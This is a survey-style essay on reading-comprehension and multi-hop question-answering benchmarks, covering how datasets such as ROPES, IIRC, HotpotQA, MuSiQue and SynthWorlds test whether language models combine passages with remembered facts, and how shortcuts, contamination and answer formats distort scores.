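One question is which of four things would let the most heat through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. The fact that metal conducts heat is in the book, but the reader must also know that steel is a metal and what a conductor does. However, the spoon stands out even to someone who has not read the question, because two of the other options are clothes and two contain the word "cotton".

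Mihaylov and colleagues built a program that looked only at the options and chose the one least like the others. It got 50.2% right. None of the systems they tested without special help did much better, while people got about 92%. In a sample of 100 training questions, 21 did not need the fact from the book.

A model given the science fact that each question's author had in mind reached 55.8% accuracy. Adding the author's second fact raised this to 76.9%. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right common knowledge, although some of the gain may come from second facts that reveal the answer. In a question about the Moon's surface, for example, the second fact is that craters are large cavities caused by explosions, and the correct option is that the surface contains large cavities caused by explosions.

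*Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROPES, a dataset of 14,322 questions, each accompanied by a background paragraph and a situation. Crowdworkers read a background paragraph from a textbook or Wikipedia that described a cause and its effect. They then invented a situation to which it applied and wrote questions that required both texts. Every answer is a span of the situation or the question.

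One background paragraph explains that adding iodide to people's diet, for example through table salt, can treat certain developmental difficulties. In the situation, Salt village uses regular salt and Sand village uses iodized salt. The question is which village had more people with developmental difficulties. Ren, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Reasoning over Paragraph Effects in Situation*, divide the inference into five steps:

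1. Find the two things to compare, Salt village and Sand village.
2. Find the cause (iodized salt) and the effect (developmental difficulties).
3. Work out how they are related. More iodized salt means fewer difficulties.
4. Compare the villages on the cause. Sand village uses more iodized salt.
5. Conclude that Salt village had more people with difficulties.

The steps are simple but easy to mix up. In explaining the fourth one, Ren and colleagues themselves swap the two villages.

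A reader who has never heard of iodine can answer this question, so ROPES mainly tests whether a model can apply a principle. But 13 of 100 sampled questions also required common sense to connect the texts, such as recognizing that freezing a tray of water is an example of a liquid turning solid. A model may also have learned the principle before reading the background. ROPES does not control for this, whereas KITMUS, a later test, was built to vary where each fact is stored.

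Experts scored 89.0 F1 and the best model 61.6. Most questions have two sensible answers, such as "more" and "less", so Lin and colleagues consider the model's result little better than a guess. They also ran RoBERTa without the background paragraph. Its F1 on the development set fell from 70.2 to 55.2, so the model did use the background there. On the test set its F1 hardly changed, from 61.1 to 60.4, which suggests that it ignored the principle in the background.

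*Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (2020) gives a likely explanation for the difference. The test answers are less often noun phrases than the training answers, and they more often have to be copied from the question instead of the situation. Only seven workers wrote the training questions and two others wrote the test questions, so some of the gap between people and models may come from the change of writers. The paper recommends using the development set as the ordinary test and the official test set to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar data.

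### Facts the reader has to look up

*IIRC* (Ferguson, Gardner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a program could look up facts missing from a passage. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph and could see the titles of the pages it linked to, but not their contents. They wrote questions intended to require the paragraph and at least one linked page. Because they had not seen those pages, they could not borrow the answers' wording. (NoLiMa, a later test on long texts, deliberately removes such overlap in wording.) A second group of workers followed the links to look for answers and found none for about 30% of the questions.

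The dataset has 13,441 questions. An answer can be a span, a number, "yes" or "no", or a statement that the question has no answer.

According to one paragraph, the poet Wilhelm Müller fought in the Prussian army at Lützen, Bautzen, Hanau and Kulm. The question is which of these battles had the most casualties. The reader has to notice that the paragraph gives no casualty figures, open the pages on the four battles, add up the losses in each and compare the totals.

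| Battle | Losses on the linked page | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lützen | 19,655 French, 8,500 Prussian, 3,500 Russian | 31,655 |
| Bautzen | About 20,000 on both sides together | About 20,000 |
| Hanau | 4,500 French, 9,000 allied | 13,500 |
| Kulm | More than half of 34,000 French, about 13,000 allied | More than 30,000 |

Lützen comes out ahead, but not securely, because the page on Kulm gives only a minimum for the French losses.

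Ferguson and colleagues' program chose which links to follow, picked a piece of text from each linked page, and passed the text to a reading model that could also do arithmetic. It scored 31.1 F1, against 88.4 for people. With the correct links supplied it reached only 32.5, but with the correct text as well it reached 70.3. The main obstacle was therefore finding the right part of a page, but the program also made errors in reading and calculation, since it still scored 18 points below people when given the correct text.

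As with Cosmos QA, a model trained on IIRC can learn that the paragraph is never enough to answer the question. Ferguson and colleagues tested this by adding questions from SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, which can be answered without following links, until they made up a fifth of the training data. The model's F1 on IIRC's development questions fell from 35.6 to 28.0 because it more often failed to follow links it needed.

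Not every IIRC question requires a search. One question is about the country where a man named Bain attended seminars. The paragraph says they took place at the University of Geneva, so anyone who remembers that Geneva is in Switzerland can answer without opening the linked page. A language model trained on Wikipedia can likewise answer some IIRC questions from memory.

In all these datasets, the question indicates what to look for. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a dataset of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that come without passages and leave the steps for answering them implicit. The question in the title takes three steps: find out when Aristotle lived, find out when the laptop was invented, and check whether he lived late enough to use one. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" takes the same steps but states them explicitly.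 Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the steps are implicit if describing them takes content words that are not in the question.

"Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?" introduced the StrategyQA benchmark. Its question writers saw only the title of a Wikipedia page, a short description and the required answer, so that their questions would not echo a text. Eight models filtered out easy questions, and three of them were repeatedly retrained on the new data so that writers could not rely on one trick. Other workers broke each question into steps and found Wikipedia paragraphs for each step.

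The researchers correctly answered 87% of a sample of 100 questions with access to Wikipedia, while their best baseline model scored about 66%. Always giving the more common answer would score 53.9%. One of their models scored 63.6% both without any paragraphs and with paragraphs from a search based on the question, probably because the first ten results contained only 17% of the relevant paragraphs. It scored 70.7% when given the relevant paragraphs.

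### What the answer format measures

Here are the seven datasets with their scores at release. The percentages are accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Source of the missing fact | Answer format | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | Memory | Name from the passage | 91.69 F1 | 46.65 F1 |
| Cosmos QA | Memory | Four options | 94.0% | 68.4% |
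| QuAIL | Memory, for five of nine types | Four options | Agreement only | 55.9% |
| OpenBookQA | List of facts, plus memory | Four options | About 92% | About 50% |
| ROPES | Second text | Span | 89.0 F1 | 61.6 F1 |
| IIRC | Linked pages | Span, number, yes/no or none | 88.4 F1 | 31.1 F1 |
| StrategyQA | Memory or search | Yes or no | 87% | About 66% |

Like SQuAD, ReCoRD requires each answer to be a span of the passage, so it can include questions like Question A about the museum, but not Question B. IIRC also accepts spans from the linked pages, so it can include questions like Question B.

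F1 can also reward wrong answers, as it did with "fourth gallery". On a ROPES question whose answer is "Category A", the answer "Category B" scores 0.67, because the scoring treats the "A" as an article and drops it.

Multiple choice makes it possible to grade answers that the passage does not contain. This matters a great deal for Cosmos QA, where more than 83% of the correct answers are not stated in the passage. The cost is that a model can get points by guessing or from hints in the options. Suppose it truly works out a share *k* of the questions and gets the others right at a rate *g*. Then

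accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

BERT's 67.1% accuracy on Cosmos QA gives *k* = 56% if *g* is the 25% expected from blind guessing. If *g* is instead the 40.3% that BERT scored when given only the options, *k* falls to 45%. This correction is rough, since hints in the options may help most on questions that a model would have got right anyway.

Elimination is harder to correct for. If Question B offered the years 476, 1453, 1806 and 1922, a reader who knew no history could still learn from Question A that the empire existed in 1900 and rule out every option but 1922.

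Huang and colleagues removed the answer options from Cosmos QA questions and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write its own answers. They counted an answer as correct only if all three human judges accepted it. GPT-2 got 11.0% right before training on the dataset and 29.0% after, while BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers, rose only from 41.9 to 44.5. Free-form answers avoid the hints in the options, but grading them well required human judges.

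Answer format matters more with newer models. *Omanic* (2026) describes a multi-hop benchmark scored both as multiple choice and as short free answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B, an open-weight reasoning model, got 75.9% of the multiple-choice questions right without a chain-of-thought prompt and 72.7% with one. On free answers, the prompt raised its exact match score from 1.7% to 41.3%. An improvement that large in combining facts should also have raised the multiple-choice score, so the gain probably comes mostly from how the model worded its answers. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prompt raised the multiple-choice score but lowered the free-answer scores. *Omanic* attributes the drop to a failure to extract the answer from the model's output.

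### Scores from 2025 and 2026

There are few recent results on these datasets, partly because many researchers still evaluate old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that the most capable model a paper evaluated was GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 and in 185 of 3,868 from 2026.

StrategyQA has recent scores, but they are hard to trust. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) gives these values for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

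| Model | Score on StrategyQA |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.704 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.624 |
| Phi-2 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.432 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.368 |

At face value, the best of these scores is only slightly above the 2021 baseline. But LLaMA-3.1-70B scored below Phi-2, a far smaller model, and below the score of about 0.5 expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Lack of knowledge is not a plausible explanation. The study had to infer a yes or no from what each model wrote, and for LLaMA the inferred answer often changed when the model answered the same question again. The scoring may well have missed correct answers. The table therefore does not show that StrategyQA separates good reasoners from bad ones. Also, none of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

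OpenBookQA is still part of HELM, a standard suite of language-model tests. HELM counts an answer as correct only if the model gives the right letter. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses HELM's results for 22 models to compare OpenBookQA with its own measure of common sense. The test set has only 500 questions, so a score of 95% has a margin of error of about two points either way, which is too wide to rank strong models with similar scores.

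Scores for 2026 models on OpenBookQA and Cosmos QA are hard to find. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) notes that ReCoRD reached a wide audience when it joined SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, in July 2019. The scores published with ReCoRD, ROPES, QuAIL and IIRC come from models of 2018 to 2020, so they cannot show whether these datasets still distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones.

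Even with new scores, flawed questions would limit what we can learn from the highest ones. Zhang and colleagues judged 6 of the 100 ReCoRD questions they sampled to be ambiguous. Rogers and colleagues found problems in 11% to 17% of the QuAIL questions they checked, mostly more than one correct answer. Once models' error rates fall below the share of flawed questions, differences between their scores may largely reflect how well they predict the answer key.

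ReCoRD's questions are sentences from published news articles, so a model may also have seen the answers in training. To guard against cheating, Zhang and colleagues collected 22,000 additional articles for the development and test sets, but those were on public websites too. A model trained on the article about Led Zeppelin may have memorized the missing word, "Taurus".

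## Tests that separate reading from remembering

A model can answer correctly without combining the passage with what it knows. It may have memorised the answer, as with "Taurus", matched words in the question to words in the passage, or guessed. Even without answer options, a model that read only Questions A and B would have a fair chance of guessing 1922, because only a few well-known empires existed in 1900 and have ended since.

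To test whether a model found an answer in the text or remembered it, researchers remove part of the input, replace real names with invented ones, or ask about documents too new to be in the training data.

### Removing the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained reading models on data in which either the question or the passage was useless. To make the question useless, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question but kept the original answer. To make the passage useless, they replaced it with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them.

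The bAbI dataset has 20 tasks, with stories and questions generated from templates that use a vocabulary of only 150 words. Models given only the passage, without the question, scored at least 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. They scored 100% on one task, and on another they did better without the question (60%) than with it (39%). Some bAbI tasks have yes-or-no answers, so 50% on those is no better than chance, but chance does not explain the highest scores.

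Results on four other tests varied widely:

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What (news, missing person) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN (news, missing name) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | 79.1 F1 | 4.0 F1 | 14.8 F1 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a book and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. When the missing word was a verb, the passage did not help models at all. SQuAD was a much better test of reading, partly because a model has to find a span in the text instead of choosing from a short list.

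These models predate the large language models that store many facts, so their question-only scores are weak evidence of what a modern model could remember. The test also can't distinguish a careful reader from a program that matches words, because both need the question and the passage and will fail when either is missing. SQuAD's low scores therefore don't show that models understood its passages.

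Low and high scores both need interpreting. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT normally and then deleted words from the test questions. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 75.6 F1 with the full question, 22.8 with only the first word and 49.5 with no question. About half of the test questions have no answer, so a program that always declined to answer would score about as well as BERT did with no question.

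Their result on Natural Questions, whose questions are real Google searches, is harder to dismiss. BERT scored 73.5 F1 with the full question and 50.3 with only its first word. A crude program scored 35.9 by returning the first person in the text for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. For many of these questions, knowing the type of answer was nearly enough to find it.

### Two-paragraph questions that take one paragraph

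HotpotQA was supposed to make such shortcuts useless by requiring facts from two places. Crowdworkers saw several Wikipedia documents and wrote questions that required all of them, according to *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024). They also marked the sentences they had used. The dataset contains 112,779 questions with answers.

In the standard version, a model receives ten paragraphs. Two are the "gold" paragraphs the worker wrote the question from, and eight are distractors that a search program picked because they share words with the question. Most questions are bridge questions, in which one paragraph identifies something and the other gives the requested fact about it. The rest compare two things, such as the birth dates of two writers.

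One bridge question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The intended hops are:

1. The reserve protects the bonobo (first gold paragraph).
2. People formerly called the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee (second gold paragraph).

But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the former name there without learning what lives in the reserve.

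Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could use only this kind of shortcut. It read the question with one paragraph at a time, proposed an answer from each, and returned the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. Because it never saw two paragraphs together, it could not combine facts from them. It still scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time.

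The researchers also sorted 100 bridge questions by what it took to answer them. Here are the results, with the examples reworded:

| What the question required | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? |
| One, because no distractor offered a rival answer | 35% | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? |
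| One, because part of the question was enough | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| One, because it had only one hop | 8% | When did the band Poison release a particular album? |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Comparison questions were a better test, since the model scored only slightly above chance on most of them.

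People also did well without the linking paragraph. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without the linking one. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that people can answer in one hop. However, some students may have remembered that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer. They would then have made both hops, one of them from memory, which is what Question B requires.

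When researchers chose the distractor paragraphs most likely to mislead the single-paragraph model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining it on distractors of the same kind raised the score to 60.1, reversing most of the drop.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence with the answer calls the Oberoi Group "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so a model can find it by matching words. Picking the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so such a model could probably answer fewer than 57.2% of the questions.

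They also tested guessing by turning HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine randomly chosen names from the documents as wrong options. A model that saw the question and the options but no text got 68.0% right. The best model trained on the same format got 70.0% with the text. Random options are often of the wrong type (a person when the question asks for a city), so changing the format this way can easily remove the need to read. The result does not apply to the original HotpotQA, where models have to select a span.

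### How MuSiQue tries to force every hop

MuSiQue, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2022, starts from single-hop questions and joins them. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, who borrowed the method, give this example:

1. Where did Billy Giles die? (Belfast)
2. What part of the United Kingdom is Belfast in? (Northern Ireland)
3. What is the currency of Northern Ireland? (the pound sterling)

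The combined question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" It names neither Belfast nor Northern Ireland, so the reader has to find both bridge entities.

Even with the bridge entities hidden, a reader could answer this question as easily as the one about the bonobo if only one paragraph mentioned a currency. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) explains that MuSiQue's designers therefore also tested whether each later step needs the answer to the one before.

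None of this stops a model from remembering the facts. MuSiQue's designers wanted questions that models could not answer without the text, but Gu and colleagues cite a result of over 26% F1 for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, with no documents at all. The questions draw on public facts, and a model that has learned those facts can skip the reading. (Questions answered entirely from memory have shortcuts of their own.)

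### The chain gain

Barati and colleagues propose a measure that checks for both problems at once, the single-paragraph shortcut and the remembered answer. A tester asks the same question with both gold paragraphs, with each one alone and with neither. The chain gain is then

chain gain = *M*(both) − max{*M*(first only), *M*(second only), *M*(neither)},

where *M* is the model's score. Subtracting the highest of the three partial scores means that a single easy route to the answer is enough to bring the gain down to about zero.

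The Hefferline question needs both paragraphs, but the bonobo question does not. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a tester runs each question 100 times, always with the eight distractors in place, and records the share of correct answers.

| Gold paragraphs supplied | Hefferline's city | Bonobo's former name |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Linking paragraph only | 0.35 | 0.30 |
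| Answer paragraph only | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Chain gain** | **0.55** | **0.01** |

For Hefferline, the gain is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so having both paragraphs makes a large difference. For the bonobo, it is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, because the answer paragraph alone is nearly enough. The distractors matter because if the tester supplied only the paragraph on Hefferline's university, with no other universities to choose from, the model would probably pick the right city by default.

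The tester also has to calculate the gain for each question before averaging. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a dataset from the first paragraph alone and the other half from the second alone. Every question then has a gain of zero. But if the tester averages the scores first, the model scores 0.5 with either paragraph alone and 1 with both, which gives a misleading gain of 0.5.

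A model can have a low chain gain without taking a shortcut. For example, a model that reads in the linking paragraph that Hefferline taught at Columbia University, and remembers that Columbia is in New York, might score 0.88 without the answer paragraph. The chain gain would then drop to 0.02, even though the model had combined a fact from the text with one from memory. The measure tests whether a model connects two stated facts, so a question's gain falls when the model already knows one of them. Barati and colleagues note that a high gain is evidence that the model benefits from both hops but does not prove that it reasoned faithfully.

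XHotpotQA, a dataset by Barati and colleagues, makes word matching harder by translating HotpotQA into 24 languages and mixing languages within each item. In one item, the question is in Portuguese and the two gold paragraphs are in Swedish and Dutch. Barati and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the supporting sentences. The models scored 10 to 16 F1 points lower when the question and the two gold paragraphs were in three different languages than when one of the paragraphs was in the question's language. Having fewer word matches may explain part of this gap, but so may translation errors and the need to translate an answer that the model could otherwise copy.

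### Replacing real names with invented ones

Removing a fact from a model's memory is harder than removing a paragraph from a test, but a tester can make the memory useless by changing the names. The CNN dataset was an early example, replacing every name with an anonymous marker. Who-did-What kept the names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models did well on partial input from it because they had memorised things about particular people.

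Anonymous markers also hide useful information, such as whether a name belongs to a city or a person. SynthWorlds avoids this by building two matching collections of documents, one with real names and one with plausible invented names. The steps are:

1. A program samples connected facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver, and Vancouver takes its name from George Vancouver.
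2. A language model invents names of the same kind. Ryan Reynolds becomes Derek Veylan, Vancouver becomes Metronis and George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis, so the city still shares its namesake's name. All dates shift by the same amount.
3. A language model writes a page about each renamed person, place or thing. The invented names give it no reason to add facts from memory.
4. A language model puts the real names back to produce the matching page.
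5. The program composes multi-hop questions in the manner of MuSiQue, with a real and an invented version of each.

The real version of one question asks who Ryan Reynolds's birth city is named after. The invented version asks the same about Derek Veylan and requires the same two hops.

Gu and colleagues left out figures such as heights and populations, because a height of 8,848 metres identifies a mountain as Everest even under another name. They also told GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, that each invented page described something real and asked what it was. They discarded every page it recognised. The final collections have more than 6,000 pages each and share 1,200 questions.

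The knowledge advantage gap is the difference between a model's scores on the two versions:

*KA* = *P*_real − *P*_invented.

Because the versions differ only in names and dates, the gap estimates how much the model gains from already knowing the real world. These are the F1 scores of GPT-5-mini:

| Text available | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
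| Pages from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Pages from searches alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All needed pages, plus distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The closed-book score of 0.2 shows that the renaming worked. Letting the model search once widened the gap slightly, partly because the search worked less well on invented names. It found 45% of the needed pages, compared with 56% for real names, perhaps because the search system also relies on a language model. Memory probably also helped when the search missed a page. A model that has found Ryan Reynolds's birthplace but not the page on Vancouver can supply the city's namesake from memory, which is impossible for an invented name like Metronis.

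The gap disappeared when the model had every page it needed. It reversed for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored 73.6 on real names and 82.8 on invented ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts interfered with the models' use of the text. The scoring may also contribute, since real people and places tend to have several names, and a model may answer with one it learned in training that doesn't match the reference answer. The models tested date from 2025 and earlier, so the size of the gaps may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, though even those could only guess at facts about invented people without the text.

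A second task shows memory and reading working together. A model has to get from one page to another by following links, such as from a person to a city. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. Letting it read the pages raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%. In one attempt to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area, a model wrote that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page the model had visited mentioned Belgium. This is a sensible use of background knowledge, but it adds to the gap between results with real and invented names just as a memorised answer would.

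Renaming makes questions like those about the museum unanswerable because it removes the names that readers need to recognize. If the guide said that the third gallery holds coins struck under Oreth the Bold and the fourth holds coins struck under Velmar, nobody could answer Question A. A tester could add a page saying that Oreth ruled an empire that lasted until 1961, but then every fact would be in the text and the question would no longer test background knowledge. Renaming preserves general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors, so it still works for a question like the Cosmos QA one about needing help to get dressed, but not for one that depends on knowing that Sting is a musician.

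### Questions from recent documents

A test that uses documents written after a model's training can keep real names. It also guards against contamination, the overlap between a benchmark and the model's training data. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, show why this matters by asking three Alibaba models to answer CRAG, a set of questions from March 2024, without any documents.

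| Model | Training data ends | Films | Sports | Fast-changing sports facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% | 27.4% |

When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021) and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). The newer models may also be more capable in general. The researchers note that ratings on a chatbot leaderboard rose by only 6.7%, but such ratings have no natural zero, so that percentage can't be compared with a rise in accuracy. The column on fast-changing facts is better evidence, because a recent sports result can't be worked out by reasoning. But the figures don't show whether the newest model was trained on CRAG's questions or only on news containing the answers.

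The same paper introduces HybridRAG-Bench, which draws its questions from recent research papers so that models will not have memorized the facts themselves. A program extracts facts from the papers and links them into a graph. It then picks a path through the graph, and a language model turns the path and the supporting text into a question. A language model also checks the questions and removes any that cannot be answered from the supplied material. The first version has 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, policy and bioinformatics, about a third of them multi-hop.

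Without documents, the four models tested still got roughly 23% to 44% of the questions right when they answered directly, although they should have scored close to zero if recency had removed all help from memory. The type of question explains some of this. Qwen2.5-72B got only 7% to 18% of the multi-hop questions right, depending on the field and difficulty. It got 56% to 69% of the counterfactual questions right, and 83% to 92% with chain of thought. Counterfactual questions change a detail and ask what would follow, so a sensible guess is often good enough.

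New papers also repeat old facts. A 2025 paper on reinforcement learning may describe a method from 2015, and a question about that method is new only in its wording. The best search system raised Qwen2.5-72B's multi-hop scores to between 49% and 66%, so the documents helped. That system and the software that builds the benchmark's graphs come from the same earlier work, which may give the system an advantage.

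A paper that is new to one model may be in the training data of the next, so HybridRAG-Bench was designed to be easy to regenerate from later papers. Its quality check removes questions that need outside knowledge, so, like SynthWorlds, it can show that a model uses documents but not that the model adds a missing fact to them.

A tester could keep the rulers' names and change the museum, so that one version of the guide puts Suleiman's coins in the third gallery and another puts them in the fourth. A model that always picks the same gallery gets Question A right in only one version. A model that guesses at random between the two galleries has a one-in-four chance of getting both versions right, compared with one in two for a single version. For Question B, the tester could replace Suleiman with Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary, which changes the answer from 1922 to 1918. A model that guessed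 1922 from the wording of the questions would give 1922 again. The tester would still need a closed-book test to check that the model knows both dates, or could train it on invented facts to be sure of what it has learned.

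## Composing known facts without a passage

To answer Question B about the museum, a reader takes Suleiman's name from the guide and supplies the rest from memory: he ruled the Ottoman Empire, and that empire ended in 1922. A model that picks the right gallery can still fail if it can't recall one of these facts or can't combine them. Researchers study this part of the task separately by dropping the passage and asking, for example, "In what year did the empire ruled by Suleiman the Magnificent end?" A model that cannot answer this closed-book version has little chance with Question B, though the closed-book version does not test reading. In most of these experiments, the model has to answer without chain of thought.

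### Storing a fact and recalling it

Before a model can combine two facts, it has to recall each of them. A wrong answer to a one-hop question may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original setting. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer would appear, and either continues the sentence or answers a question about it. It tries each task eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers on at least one task are right.

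A fact counts as known only if the model, without seeing the Wikipedia text, answers each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two direct questions ask for the item the text mentions second, and two reverse questions ask for the item it mentions first. If the text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

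The strongest models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without chain of thought, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them, and even with it they missed 11% to 12%. For small models, missing knowledge was the bigger problem. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest.

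The definitions exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but counts as known only if the model passes all four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four tests would pass them all for only 75% of facts. But the definitions can't explain the whole contrast, since GPT-5 recalled just 82.9% of its encoded facts even when only the direct questions counted.

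Recall also depended on the fact's popularity and the direction of the question. In the table below, popular and rare facts come from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages, and all percentages are shares of encoded facts.

| Model | Facts or questions | Recalled without chain of thought | Recalled with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% |
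| GPT-5 | Direct questions | 82.9% | About 95% |
| GPT-5 | Reverse questions | 74% | About 93% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a much smaller difference than in recall. If the museum guide named an obscure ruler instead of Suleiman, a model might miss Question B even though it had stored which empire that ruler governed. But the models did well on the encoding test, which surrounds the fact with familiar text, so a passage that resembles a model's training text may make the missing fact easier to recall.

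Earlier research called models' difficulty with reverse questions the "reversal curse" and often took it to mean that models store a fact in one direction only. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when models chose from four options. But a model given "Oasis" as an option can check where Oasis first played, which uses the fact in its original direction. Multiple choice therefore doesn't show that the model has stored the reverse link.

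Their evidence on chain of thought is stronger. In models trained to reason before answering, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each question takes only one hop, so the extra text probably helped the models find a stored fact rather than deduce it.

### When a model knows both parts but misses the whole

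In 2022 Press and colleagues measured how often a model fails to combine facts that it can recall separately. Their compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly:

compositionality gap = (both parts right, whole question wrong) / (both parts right).

If a model can answer both parts of 200 questions separately but misses 80 of the combined questions, its gap is 80/200, or 40%. The gap was about 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3 models, whatever their size. As Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations, so the gap did not shrink.

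A small gap does not prove that a model combines facts, because the model may be using a shortcut. Given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a model could answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying John Lennon, because her name often occurs near the song's title. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for such cases among 82,020 two-hop prompts by deleting parts of them. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the prompt for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the prompts, depending on the model.

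A stricter test from late 2024 targets the source of the shortcut by excluding every question whose first and last entities may have appeared together in the training data. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer the United States only because it has often seen her name near that country's. Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so such a check has to use public text instead and will miss some pairs.

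The results on the remaining questions depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. Among questions whose parts they knew, the best models answered 80% correctly when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year. These figures correspond to compositionality gaps of 20% and 95%, so a single average for a model can hide large differences between bridge types. The difference may be because writers describe countries at length but rarely treat a year as a subject with facts of its own. The bridge in Question B is an empire, which is probably one of the easier types.

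### Two hops and more in 2026

A dataset from January 2026 also tries to rule out shortcuts, and many of its bridge entities are numbers. Its questions follow a recipe:

1. Start with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death.
2. Use that number to look something up, such as a chemical element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus the number.
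3. For a longer chain, ask something about the result, such as the state's flower or the day of the month on which the prizewinner was born.

A two-hop example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the state whose position in an ordering of the states equals Pushkin's age at death. The dataset links largely unrelated facts so that few documents are likely to contain both ends of a chain. It also has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

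| Model, answering without chain of thought | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
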